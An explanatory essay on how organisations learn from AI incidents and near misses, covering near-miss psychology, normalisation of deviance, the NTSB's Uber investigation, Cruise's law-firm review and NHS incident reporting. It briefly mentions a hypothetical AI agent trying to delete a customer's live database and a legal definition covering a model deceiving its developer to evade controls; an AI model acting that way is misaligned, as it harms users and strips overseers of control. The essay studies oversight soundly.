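# How organisations learn from AI incidents and near misses: access, independence and the power to change practice

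## What it takes for organisations to learn from failures and near misses

When a hazardous technology fails, or nearly fails, the people who run it can find out why and change how they work. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and several other industries have spent decades building institutions to do this, including confidential reporting schemes, internal reviews and public investigators. Companies and governments are now setting up similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in management, psychology and sociology have studied why organisations so often record the cause of a failure without changing how they work.

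### Incidents, near misses and learning

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to harm or to a breach of set limits. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because a safeguard held. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that official definitions are mostly narrower and differ from one another. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts only events that harmed health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act likewise leaves near misses out of the "serious incidents" that companies must report. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" events. California's law covers one kind of event even if nobody is injured, in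 which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. These differences matter because a company has no legal duty to report an event that falls outside the definition.

Organisational learning is a lasting change in how an organisation works that results from what it found out. In the best-known account of the idea, the management theorist Chris Argyris (1982) wrote in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* that an organisation learns to the extent that it identifies and corrects errors, and that it must also be able to recognise when it cannot do so. He distinguished two types of learning using the example of a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Switching the heat on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, because it corrects the error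 without changing the instruction. Double-loop learning would be the thermostat questioning whether 68 is the right setting.

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, tries to delete a customer's live database at a software company and fails only because a password happened to expire that morning. Blocking the delete command would be single-loop learning, and may well be worth doing. Double-loop learning would mean asking why agents get access to live databases by default, and why the release schedule leaves no time to review agents' permissions.

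Argyris thought that nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop, meaning that people correct errors without questioning the objectives behind them, and that audits and quality control exist to produce this kind of learning. It works when nobody has to question those objectives, or the competence and loyalty of the people involved. Errors become much harder to find once somebody might get into trouble. He described the top managers of a large newspaper who competed bitterly with each other and believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the conflict. A year after they got both, some errors had gone, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. He explained that senior people are distant from the work, so they have to judge junior people by abstract figures that leave out the circumstances. Junior people protect themselves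 by withholding or doctoring information. Their superiors respond with closer control, which makes the juniors more defensive still.

### What near misses offer, and how people misread them

Near misses ought to ease this problem. They are more frequent than accidents, so an organisation can gather many before it suffers one disaster. The evidence is usually intact, since the equipment still works and the witnesses are alive. When no one is injured, a lawsuit is less likely and lawyers have less reason to advise silence. In *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, an article for managers, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen point out that dramatic narrow escapes are much rarer than small failures in daily business that do no immediate harm and draw no comment. After seven years of research in dozens of companies, at NASA and in the laboratory, they reported that several near misses had preceded every disaster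 and business crisis they studied (quoted in a 2019 blog post, also titled *How to Avoid Catastrophe*). This finding cannot give the odds that any one near miss will end in a catastrophe, because it looks back from disasters, and companies that never had one may have had just as many close calls.

The same researchers found that people mostly ignore or misread near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, ran two sets of experiments to find out why. The first set tested how people assign blame and credit. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Their ratings were similar for success and the near miss, and differed significantly only for failure. A manager who avoids failure by luck is therefore judged much like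 one who ran no such risk, and neither is asked to explain their decisions.

The second set of experiments examined how near misses affect the next decision. In one of them, all participants saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph describing near misses. People with the near-miss information tended to choose the riskier alternative. They also felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and the estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other.

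Some relaxation after a run of good results is reasonable, and Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were simply updating their beliefs by Bayes's rule. Suppose a manager thinks a hazard is equally likely to cause disaster once in 20 runs or once in 100, so that her average estimate of the risk is 3 per cent. The probability of ten runs without disaster is 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, if the hazard is the worse one, and 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, if it is the milder one. After ten such runs, the probability of the worse case is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.90), or 40 per cent, and by Bayes's rule her estimate of the risk should fall only slightly, from 3 per cent to about 2.6. If some of the ten were near misses, with visible damage each time, she should arguably be more worried than when she began.

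Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute rescues. People who see such an event as a disaster that did not occur go on to underestimate the danger and take more risk, according to the abstract that the security writer Schneier (2015) reproduced in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Researchers call this a resilient near miss, and call it a vulnerable one when people see it as a disaster that almost happened. People usually see near misses as resilient. Safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating them as warnings, according to AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for specialists in workplace health.

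These experiments tested individuals, mostly on invented missions, but how an organisation responds depends on more than its members' individual judgements. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University analysed anomalies from two decades of unmanned NASA missions. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that people were less likely to report near misses when NASA's safety climate was poor, and that reporting improved when leaders put safety above other goals and stressed the importance of the project. A fall in the number of reports therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether a system has become safer or its staff have stopped speaking up.

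Mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses to detect problems, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Normalisation of deviance

An organisation that repeatedly misreads near misses can come to change its idea of what is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. A practice that violates a safety norm becomes normal because it is repeated without disaster. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell the case and apply it to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*.

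On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol told NASA by teleconference that the shuttle should not fly the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the cold could cause the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, to fail. NASA launched anyway. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven astronauts died. Engineers had openly documented O-ring erosion on earlier flights, but each safe return had seemed to confirm that it was tolerable. Engineers had once had to establish that a flight was safe, but by 1986, under pressure from a schedule that had slipped several times, those who wanted to stop a launch had to prove it was unsafe. Vaughan does not attribute the decision to bad intent, since the managers who approved the launch sincerely believed in it.

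Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from the research on such failures. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance when people take the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Structural secrecy arises when the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Finally, independent oversight erodes as regulators and companies grow used to working together.

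They find all four in AI development. Companies are racing each other to release models, and the United States and China are also in a race. Developers treat good test scores and an uneventful deployment as evidence that the next, more capable model will also be safe. Safety staff may write up a worrying result but have no authority to change the decision. Developers themselves define, run and enforce many of the safety policies meant to restrain them.

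Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". They chose *Challenger* and their other historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. All of these cases ended in disaster, so they show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. The signs they point to in AI, such as revised safety policies and the departures of safety researchers, would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they propose checking whether changes to a company's safety policies follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest drift. Nobody has yet published the results of such a test on a large body of policies, so normalisation of deviance is best treated as a serious hypothesis about AI companies.

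AI may also make the drift harder to notice. An engineer can hold and measure a worn O-ring, but Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many consequential AI failures look plausible, spread across several components, and become part of normal work before anyone recognises them as hazards. Their perspective piece does not estimate how common such failures are. If their argument is right, an AI near miss may go unreported because nobody recognises it.

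### Three conditions and the questions that test them

People inside an organisation are therefore poorly placed to judge their own near misses, and they have reasons to keep bad news to themselves. An outside body, or an internal one with enough distance from the work, can help if it meets three conditions.

| Condition | Questions to ask of any review body |
|---|---|
| Openness | What could the body see? Who could read its findings? |
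| Independence | Who chose the investigators, paid them, set the scope and edited the report? Who could abolish the body? |
| Influence | Who had to answer, and by when? What changed? |

Openness counters structural secrecy, but it has to include both giving investigators information and sharing what they find. Someone investigating an AI agent would want the full transcript of each run, including the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the results. They would also want to interview staff and read the internal messages about the release date. If the findings then go only to the company's lawyers, other companies with the same weakness learn nothing from them.

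Independence means that nobody with a stake in the findings controls the inquiry. A company that sets the scope (the questions, dates and systems that investigators may examine) can limit even an honest investigator to the harmless parts of what happened. A company with a redaction right, the power to remove material from a report before publication, can similarly limit what readers learn. For reasons like these, England gave its health service a national safety investigator separate from the hospitals.

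Of the conditions for learning, public inquiries most often lack influence. Lord Laming's 2003 inquiry report on the death of Victoria Climbié, a child whom several British agencies should have protected, made 108 recommendations. In 2007 a 17-month-old boy, known as Baby P, died under the supervision of social services in the same London borough. Denyer and Pilbeam, in *Learning from failures in complex systems*, quote Laming's despair at organisations that had still not adopted what he considered basic good practice. They describe a similar pattern at the oil company BP, where a fatal refinery disaster in Texas in 2005, an oil spill in Alaska in 2006 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010 had overlapping lessons.

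Learning is difficult partly because of what inquiries recommend. Denyer and Pilbeam report that over 80 per cent of the lessons Toft and Reynolds found in public inquiries concerned organisation, management and procedure, and the rest were technical. The 30 British safety experts Denyer and Pilbeam consulted found specific rules easier to put into practice than broad principles. An organisation under pressure to respond will therefore be tempted to adopt the new rule and leave the principle for later, which is often the single-loop choice. So the share of recommendations an organisation has accepted is not a precise enough measure of what has changed.

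The conditions also conflict with each other. Suppose the software company with the expired password invites an outside reviewer, gives her every transcript and lets her talk to anyone. She has excellent access, but only as a favour, and she knows that the company may not invite her back if her report is harsh. If a law instead entitles her to the records and obliges her to publish everything, she no longer depends on the company's goodwill. But the engineer who told her he had skipped the permissions check then reads his words in the newspaper, and at the next near miss he and his colleagues say as little as they can. If she can also fine the company, managers will certainly answer her letters, but some will start recording failed deletions as routine maintenance. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that, for much the same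 reason, reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability.

No design removes these tensions entirely, and it takes years to see how well a particular compromise works. The arrangements for AI are too new to show this. As of July 2025, by Wei and Heim's count, only China and the European Union had adopted a duty to report incidents with general-purpose AI, and most of the investigations and agreements by AI companies are newer still. Older bodies in transport and health care have long records, which show whether people kept reporting after the first prosecutions, whether recommendations still had an effect after press attention faded, and what happened to an investigator who embarrassed a government. A shorter-lived experiment in cybersecurity is also useful because that field is closer to AI in its technology and commercial secrecy. The comparison with crash investigation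 is limited, since crash investigators usually have wreckage to examine and decades of agreed standards to measure it against, but it still applies to questions about who pays for an investigation, who edits the report and who must reply to it.

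## Two driverless-car crashes: a public investigator and a company's own law firm

Two American crashes of driverless cars led to different kinds of inquiry. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a public body best known for its work on plane crashes, investigated. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. The NTSB published no report on that crash, and the most detailed account of the company's conduct came from a law firm that Cruise and General Motors had hired.

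### The NTSB's design

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and separated it from the department in 1974, so that it could judge the department's agencies freely. The president nominates its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. By statute, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving any of those reasons, and Brown challenged the dismissal in court. The board is separate from the department, but it is unclear how well its members are protected from the White House.

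The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records, inspect property, and ask a court to enforce its demands. It also depends on cooperation from companies and agencies with relevant technical knowledge, which it invites to join the fact-finding under its "party system". Their engineers can decode data that outsiders could not easily read, and the parties learn early about hazards they may need to fix. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. Parties can submit their own view of the evidence, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on the cause. The board can also expel a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California because Tesla had published its own account of the evidence (Tesla said it had chosen to leave).

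The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Tempe crash, explains that the board does not assign blame and that federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it offers much less protection than a safe space, which legally protects what people tell an investigator. Litigants can still use factual reports by the board's staff, and the bar does not extend to criminal cases. The NTSB published what Uber's operator told investigators alongside the records that contradicted her. Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had earlier found no basis for charging Uber.

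The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, but it does not require companies to reply. The board publicly tracks each recommendation and grades the response, so it relies mainly on the threat of embarrassment to get its recommendations adopted.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data, including readings from its radar and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

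| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
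| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and gradual slowing begins |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

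The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software could not correctly predict her path. It predicted an object's path from its recent positions and the usual goal for that type of object. For example, it expected a vehicle to generally follow its lane. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions and started again. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk and could predict that they would cross the road only after tracking them steadily as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

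Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software did nothing for one second. Uber wanted to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to act, but the car did not alert her when that second began. After the second had passed, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

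Uber had switched off Volvo's own collision-warning and emergency-braking systems during automated driving because Uber's radars could interfere with Volvo's. Volvo's simulations suggested that the standard car, with those systems on, might have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars to prevent the interference and left Volvo's systems on.

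The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

### From a distracted operator to a company and two governments

The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of protection against automation complacency (the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works), and it traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more weight on the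 company and called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Proposed Tightened Regulations for Autonomous Vehicle Tests*.

Uber already had much of the information it needed. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators met people crossing outside crosswalks, and its training course covered such encounters. Yet its software did not assign those pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company's infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. In Argyris's terms this was single-loop learning, because Uber corrected individual operators without asking whether one person could reliably watch a car that seldom needed help. In the autumn of 2017 it had reduced the crew from two people to one, partly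 to put more cars on the road.

Uber's automated driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. The same person was therefore responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were safe.

Arizona did not require companies to apply if they tested with an operator in the car. Pennsylvania's scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had applied, and the state asked each for more information before granting a permit. The federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), invited developers to publish safety self-assessments but did not require them or evaluate their quality. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the report, while 62 had permits to test in California.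 An NTSB investigator said that some of the documents "read like marketing brochures", according to The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019).

The usual division of labour, in which NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers, suited test cars badly because the software and the operator shared the driving. The board's six recommendations therefore went well beyond Uber:

- NHTSA should make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them.
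- Arizona should require an application for testing and have experts review it before granting a permit.
- The national association of motor vehicle administrators should tell other states about the crash and encourage them to do the same.
- Uber should finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

### Macrae's five sources of failure

Carl Macrae of Nottingham University Business School analysed 48 of the Tempe documents to develop a more general theory of how AI systems fail. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) sorts what went wrong into five groups. Structural sources of risk lie in how parts of a system depend on one another. In the Uber car, one wrong classification prevented a correct prediction, which delayed the emergency response until an inattentive human was the only safeguard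 left. Organisational sources include missing expertise, weak supervision and gaps in regulation. Technological sources lie in the design and limits of the machine, such as the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Epistemic sources concern what people know, or fail to find out, about the system, and cultural sources concern their shared values and habits.

The framework helps an investigator find causes that a search for the faulty component would miss. One of its organisational patterns is "invisible automation", in which the people supervising a system cannot tell what it is doing. Uber's operator had no way of knowing that the car had detected an emergency and was holding back its brakes. Correcting the object classifier would not have fixed that problem. Macrae calls the framework provisional because he built it from a single crash, and he does not test whether it predicts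 failures elsewhere.

Macrae's sources also show what a public investigation can leave out. Of his 48 documents, 18 came from the NTSB's investigation, seven from Uber and 23 from the press. Journalists reported that some operators felt pressure to maximise their mileage, and that managers did not always act quickly on safety concerns. He notes that the press reports contained substantial information about Uber's culture that neither the NTSB nor the company's own reviews had explored.

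Police calculated that Herzberg would have passed safely in front of the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet, according to press coverage cited by Macrae. With slightly different timing, the event would have been a near miss. The software would have made the same errors and the operator would still have been watching her phone, but the NTSB would have had no crash to investigate.

### Who acted on the recommendations

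Uber changed much of its testing programme before the NTSB published its report. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. The company then carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one from a team led by a former head of the NTSB. By the time it resumed testing, in December 2018, it had put two people in each car again, installed cameras that detected inattention, created a separate safety department and removed the one-second delay. The car now braked hard even when braking could only soften an impact. In Uber's own simulation, its newer software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB attributed the organisational changes largely to the external review.

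Uber expected its safety management system to take until 2024, but it sold its self-driving division to another developer, Aurora, long before then. Uber had no test programme for the system to govern by the time the NTSB closed the recommendation. The board's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives the closing date as 26 April 2024.

NHTSA replied in writing within the 90 days and declined to make the self-assessments compulsory. NHTSA (2020) argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to grade its reply as acceptable. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) still listed recommendations on automated vehicles that required action by the transport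 department and NHTSA.

NHTSA's position has some merit. There was no agreed way to measure whether a self-driving system perceives the road well enough, and a compulsory form without a standard behind it might have led companies to submit more promotional material. The Eno Center for Transportation, a research organisation in Washington, gives another reason why agencies reject NTSB recommendations. Federal agencies must weigh the costs and benefits of their safety rules, whereas the NTSB can recommend a measure without doing so. But NHTSA's objection does not fit the Tempe recommendations well. The NTSB had conceded that standard measures did not exist, and asked for an overall judgement of whether a company had adequate safeguards, including a way to keep operators attentive. Pennsylvania was already making such judgements.

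As for Arizona, it had not changed its testing requirements when the NTSB reported, 20 months after the crash.

### Cruise and its lawyers

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of an empty Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that examined the car's data for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after a minor collision of that kind. As in Tempe, a wrong classification triggered a rule that made sense in ordinary traffic.

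Regulators needed to know about the second movement because Cruise's software was most clearly responsible for that part of the event. Cruise met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles on the morning after the crash, when more than 100 of its employees already knew about the dragging. Its staff played a video in the meetings but said nothing about the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, waited more than two weeks for the full video. Journalists saw a version that ended before the car moved again.

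On 24 October the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise handled the crash. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, including internal messages. In their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, they blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's leaders had concentrated on correcting press coverage that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. The lawyers found that staff had intended to let the video "speak for itself", and that poor internet connections had prevented, or probably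 prevented, some officials from seeing it clearly. They concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

That finding mattered greatly to the client, since the Justice Department and the financial regulator were both making inquiries. The lawyers may well have reached it honestly, and they published a harsh account of the company's leaders. But a law firm owes duties to its client, and it cannot compel regulators or unwilling former employees to give evidence. Its assignment was also mainly about disclosure, so the report covers in detail who knew what on the morning of 3 October, but covers much less about how Cruise had decided that its cars were ready to carry passengers without a driver.

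In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The state utilities commission had already imposed a $112,500 penalty.

These sums were small for Cruise, and losing its permits hurt it far more. Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after similar collisions. Its chief executive resigned, nine other senior people lost their jobs, and the company cut about a quarter of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

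### What companies must now report

NHTSA could penalise Cruise because of an order that did not exist at the time of the Tempe crash. Since June 2021, its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies cannot leave out crashes in which the software handed over control at the last moment.

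A revision that took effect in June 2025 relaxed the reporting rules. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Driver-assistance crashes no longer have to be reported merely because a vehicle was towed.

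NHTSA publishes the data, but a company can have the written description of a crash withheld as confidential business information, subject to the agency's review. This can remove the part that another developer would learn from. The order also covers only crashes, so a company has no duty to report a car that misclassifies a pedestrian for five seconds and stops a foot short of her. Aviation has a separate confidential scheme for reporting close calls, but automated driving has no federal equivalent.

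Under the order, regulators learn about failures after they happen, but the order does not provide what the NTSB asked for after Tempe. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* states that no federal requirements govern how companies manage safety risk when they test vehicles with these systems on public roads, and that the voluntary self-assessments have very limited benefit.

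### Access, independence and influence in the two inquiries

Quinn Emanuel's access to Cruise was in some respects better than the NTSB's access to Uber, because the law firm could read what executives wrote to each other within hours of the crash. But the NTSB could combine evidence from several sources. Uber's operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been looking at the car's tablet. Police obtained records from the streaming companies, and the car's data showed that she had not used the tablet. Volvo was a party to the investigation, so the NTSB also had evidence from a manufacturer that had its own interest in showing that its brakes might have worked. The NTSB then published dozens of supporting documents, which allowed Macrae and others to reanalyse the crash.

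The NTSB was clearly more independent. Neither Uber nor Arizona chose the investigators or controlled the report, and the board criticised both even though they were parties to the investigation. At Cruise, the companies under examination selected the firm, paid it, agreed its assignment and published the result. A review commissioned by a company can still be useful, and the external review at Uber led to real improvements. But neither company-commissioned review could examine the regulators with any authority. The NTSB concluded that Arizona's oversight had contributed to Herzberg's death, but a firm working for Uber could have argued this only as an excuse for its client.

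The evidence on the NTSB's influence is less favourable. Uber made its main changes before the board issued any recommendations, and the two bodies with the most left to do were NHTSA, which declined to act, and Arizona, which had not acted. In both cases, the company changed fastest after a state took away its permission to drive. It is impossible to say how much Uber would have done without the suspension, the publicity or the knowledge that federal investigators were examining its records.

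### Should AI have its own crash investigators?

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) contrasts two ways of responding when AI goes wrong, and favours the second. The first resembles that of the Blade Runners, fictional agents who hunt down rogue androids. It isolates a culprit, looks for a broken rule, punishes and keeps its methods secret. The second resembles that of air crash investigators, known in the trade as tin kickers. They examine the whole system, ask why people's actions made sense to them at the time, and involve everyone concerned while keeping control of the conclusions. They do not assign blame. Britain has had a permanent body for investigating air accidents since 1915.

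Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and colleagues including Macrae have worked out what such an investigation would need if the machine were a care robot or a toy. In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), they propose an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store what a robot sensed, decided and did, and when. Investigators would compare this record with witnesses' accounts. They also propose testing the process on staged accidents, with volunteers playing the people involved. The recorder must be installed before an accident, so someone has to decide in advance what it should store.

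The Tempe investigation provides some evidence of how well the NTSB's approach would transfer to other AI incidents. The NTSB learned nearly everything about the car's behaviour from stored data and very little from the physical damage, so the lack of wreckage in a software failure is a smaller difficulty than reliance on the developer. Investigators needed Uber to supply the data and play back the sensor readings. They would be even more dependent when investigating a large AI model, whose developer may be the only organisation able to rerun it. An investigator would need legal power to preserve the records and the exact version of the model, as well as staff able to check the developer's interpretation.

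AI products also change faster than investigators work. The NTSB took 20 months to report, and by then Uber had replaced the software in the car that killed Herzberg. A finding about one line of code would have been out of date, but other companies could still use the findings on supervision, the missing safety department and the states' failure to review test plans. This suggests that a slow investigation should concentrate on the organisation, with a short preliminary bulletin for urgent technical hazards, as is usual in aviation.

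A harder problem is who would receive the recommendations. Aviation has a single powerful regulator, and its manufacturers need that regulator's approval. When the NTSB investigated automated-car crashes, authority was split between NHTSA, a federal agency that preferred voluntary measures, and 50 states, 21 of which had no rules for testing in June 2019. General-purpose AI has no equivalent of NHTSA or a driving permit in most places where people use it. Several authors have proposed a national AI investigation board, but creating one would not give anybody the authority to act on its findings.

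Companies can also ignore an investigator. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB sent recommendations to six carmakers. Five described what they would do, while Tesla sent no official response, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Macrae reads Tesla's silence, and the five years Uber allowed itself for a safety management system, as reasons to build better arrangements urgently. They are also evidence that independence and good analysis were not enough to make an unwilling company act. Congress could at least require manufacturers to answer in public by a fixed date, as the transport department already must. NHTSA's reply to the Tempe report shows that such a duty guarantees little, but it did put the agency's reasons on record, where others could dispute them.

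## Patient-safety investigation in England

England's National Health Service (NHS) has collected reports of both near misses and actual harm in a national system since 2003, whereas American companies that run driverless cars have no duty to report near misses. NHS staff have sent in many millions of reports, yet hospitals kept repeating the same mistakes. In 2017 the government added a national investigator modelled on those in transport.

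### Millions of reports

The National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) gathered reports from England and Wales in one database. It grew out of a government report, *An Organisation with a Memory*, whose title expressed the hope of capturing the lessons of tragic incidents (Macrae and Vincent, 2014, *Learning from failure*). Staff could report anything unintended or unexpected that had harmed a patient or could have done so. By the mid-2010s they were submitting about 1.5 million reports a year.

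In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae argued that health care had copied the wrong part of aviation's approach. When a faulty orange wire is found in one aircraft, every airline flying that type can check its own, because airlines have spent decades building up the people and routines to investigate reports and fix what they find. A report is brief, often ambiguous and sometimes wrong, so it is mainly useful for deciding where to investigate. The hope was that reports would work the same way in health care, but the NHS built the forms and the database without enough investigators. Macrae compared the result to the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of old investigations that British Airways had in 1989, which would have taken a huge number of staff to search for trends.

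Some of the system's rules made this worse. Because the criteria covered almost everything, familiar events crowded out unusual ones, and falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports Macrae cites. Repeated reports of the same kind of event suggest nobody acted on the earlier ones, yet managers took a high number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. Many hospitals also sent reports to the reporter's own line manager, who could tone down bad news or use it to discipline someone. At airlines, an independent safety team normally receives the reports and answers directly to the board.

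In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice and other primary care replied that they had developed a method for drawing lessons from them. They agreed with Macrae that collecting more reports was not a sensible aim in itself. Their work suggests that the database had some value for people with the time and skill to read it, which is compatible with his complaint that the NHS had too few such people.

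The NHS has since replaced the NRLS with the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, and switched the old database off in 2024. It also changed what hospitals do after an incident. The earlier Serious Incident Framework relied on root cause analysis, a technique for tracing an event back to its underlying causes, and critics doubted that it produced good investigations or much learning. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* describes its replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, as a deliberate move away from that technique and towards culture and systems. The new framework addresses Macrae's objection more directly than the new database does, because people still have to act on what a database contains.

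### Where learning stops inside a hospital

Monazam Tabrizi and Masri (2021), in *Towards safer healthcare*, compared two English hospitals, one among the ten best performers in the NHS and the other among the 20 worst, to find where learning breaks down. They interviewed 20 clinicians in each hospital, on two similar wards, and divided learning into four stages.

| Stage | High-performing hospital | Low-performing hospital |
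|---|---|---|
| Deciding to report | 18 of 20 said the culture made it safe to share mistakes | 15 of 20 said a culture of blame could make reports less accurate |
| Filing the report | Online form worked well, though wards had few computers | Same |
| Drawing lessons | Managers analysed small and large incidents and gave feedback | Managers largely ignored small incidents and gave little feedback |
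| Changing practice | Managers issued new procedures but rarely checked that staff used them | Same |

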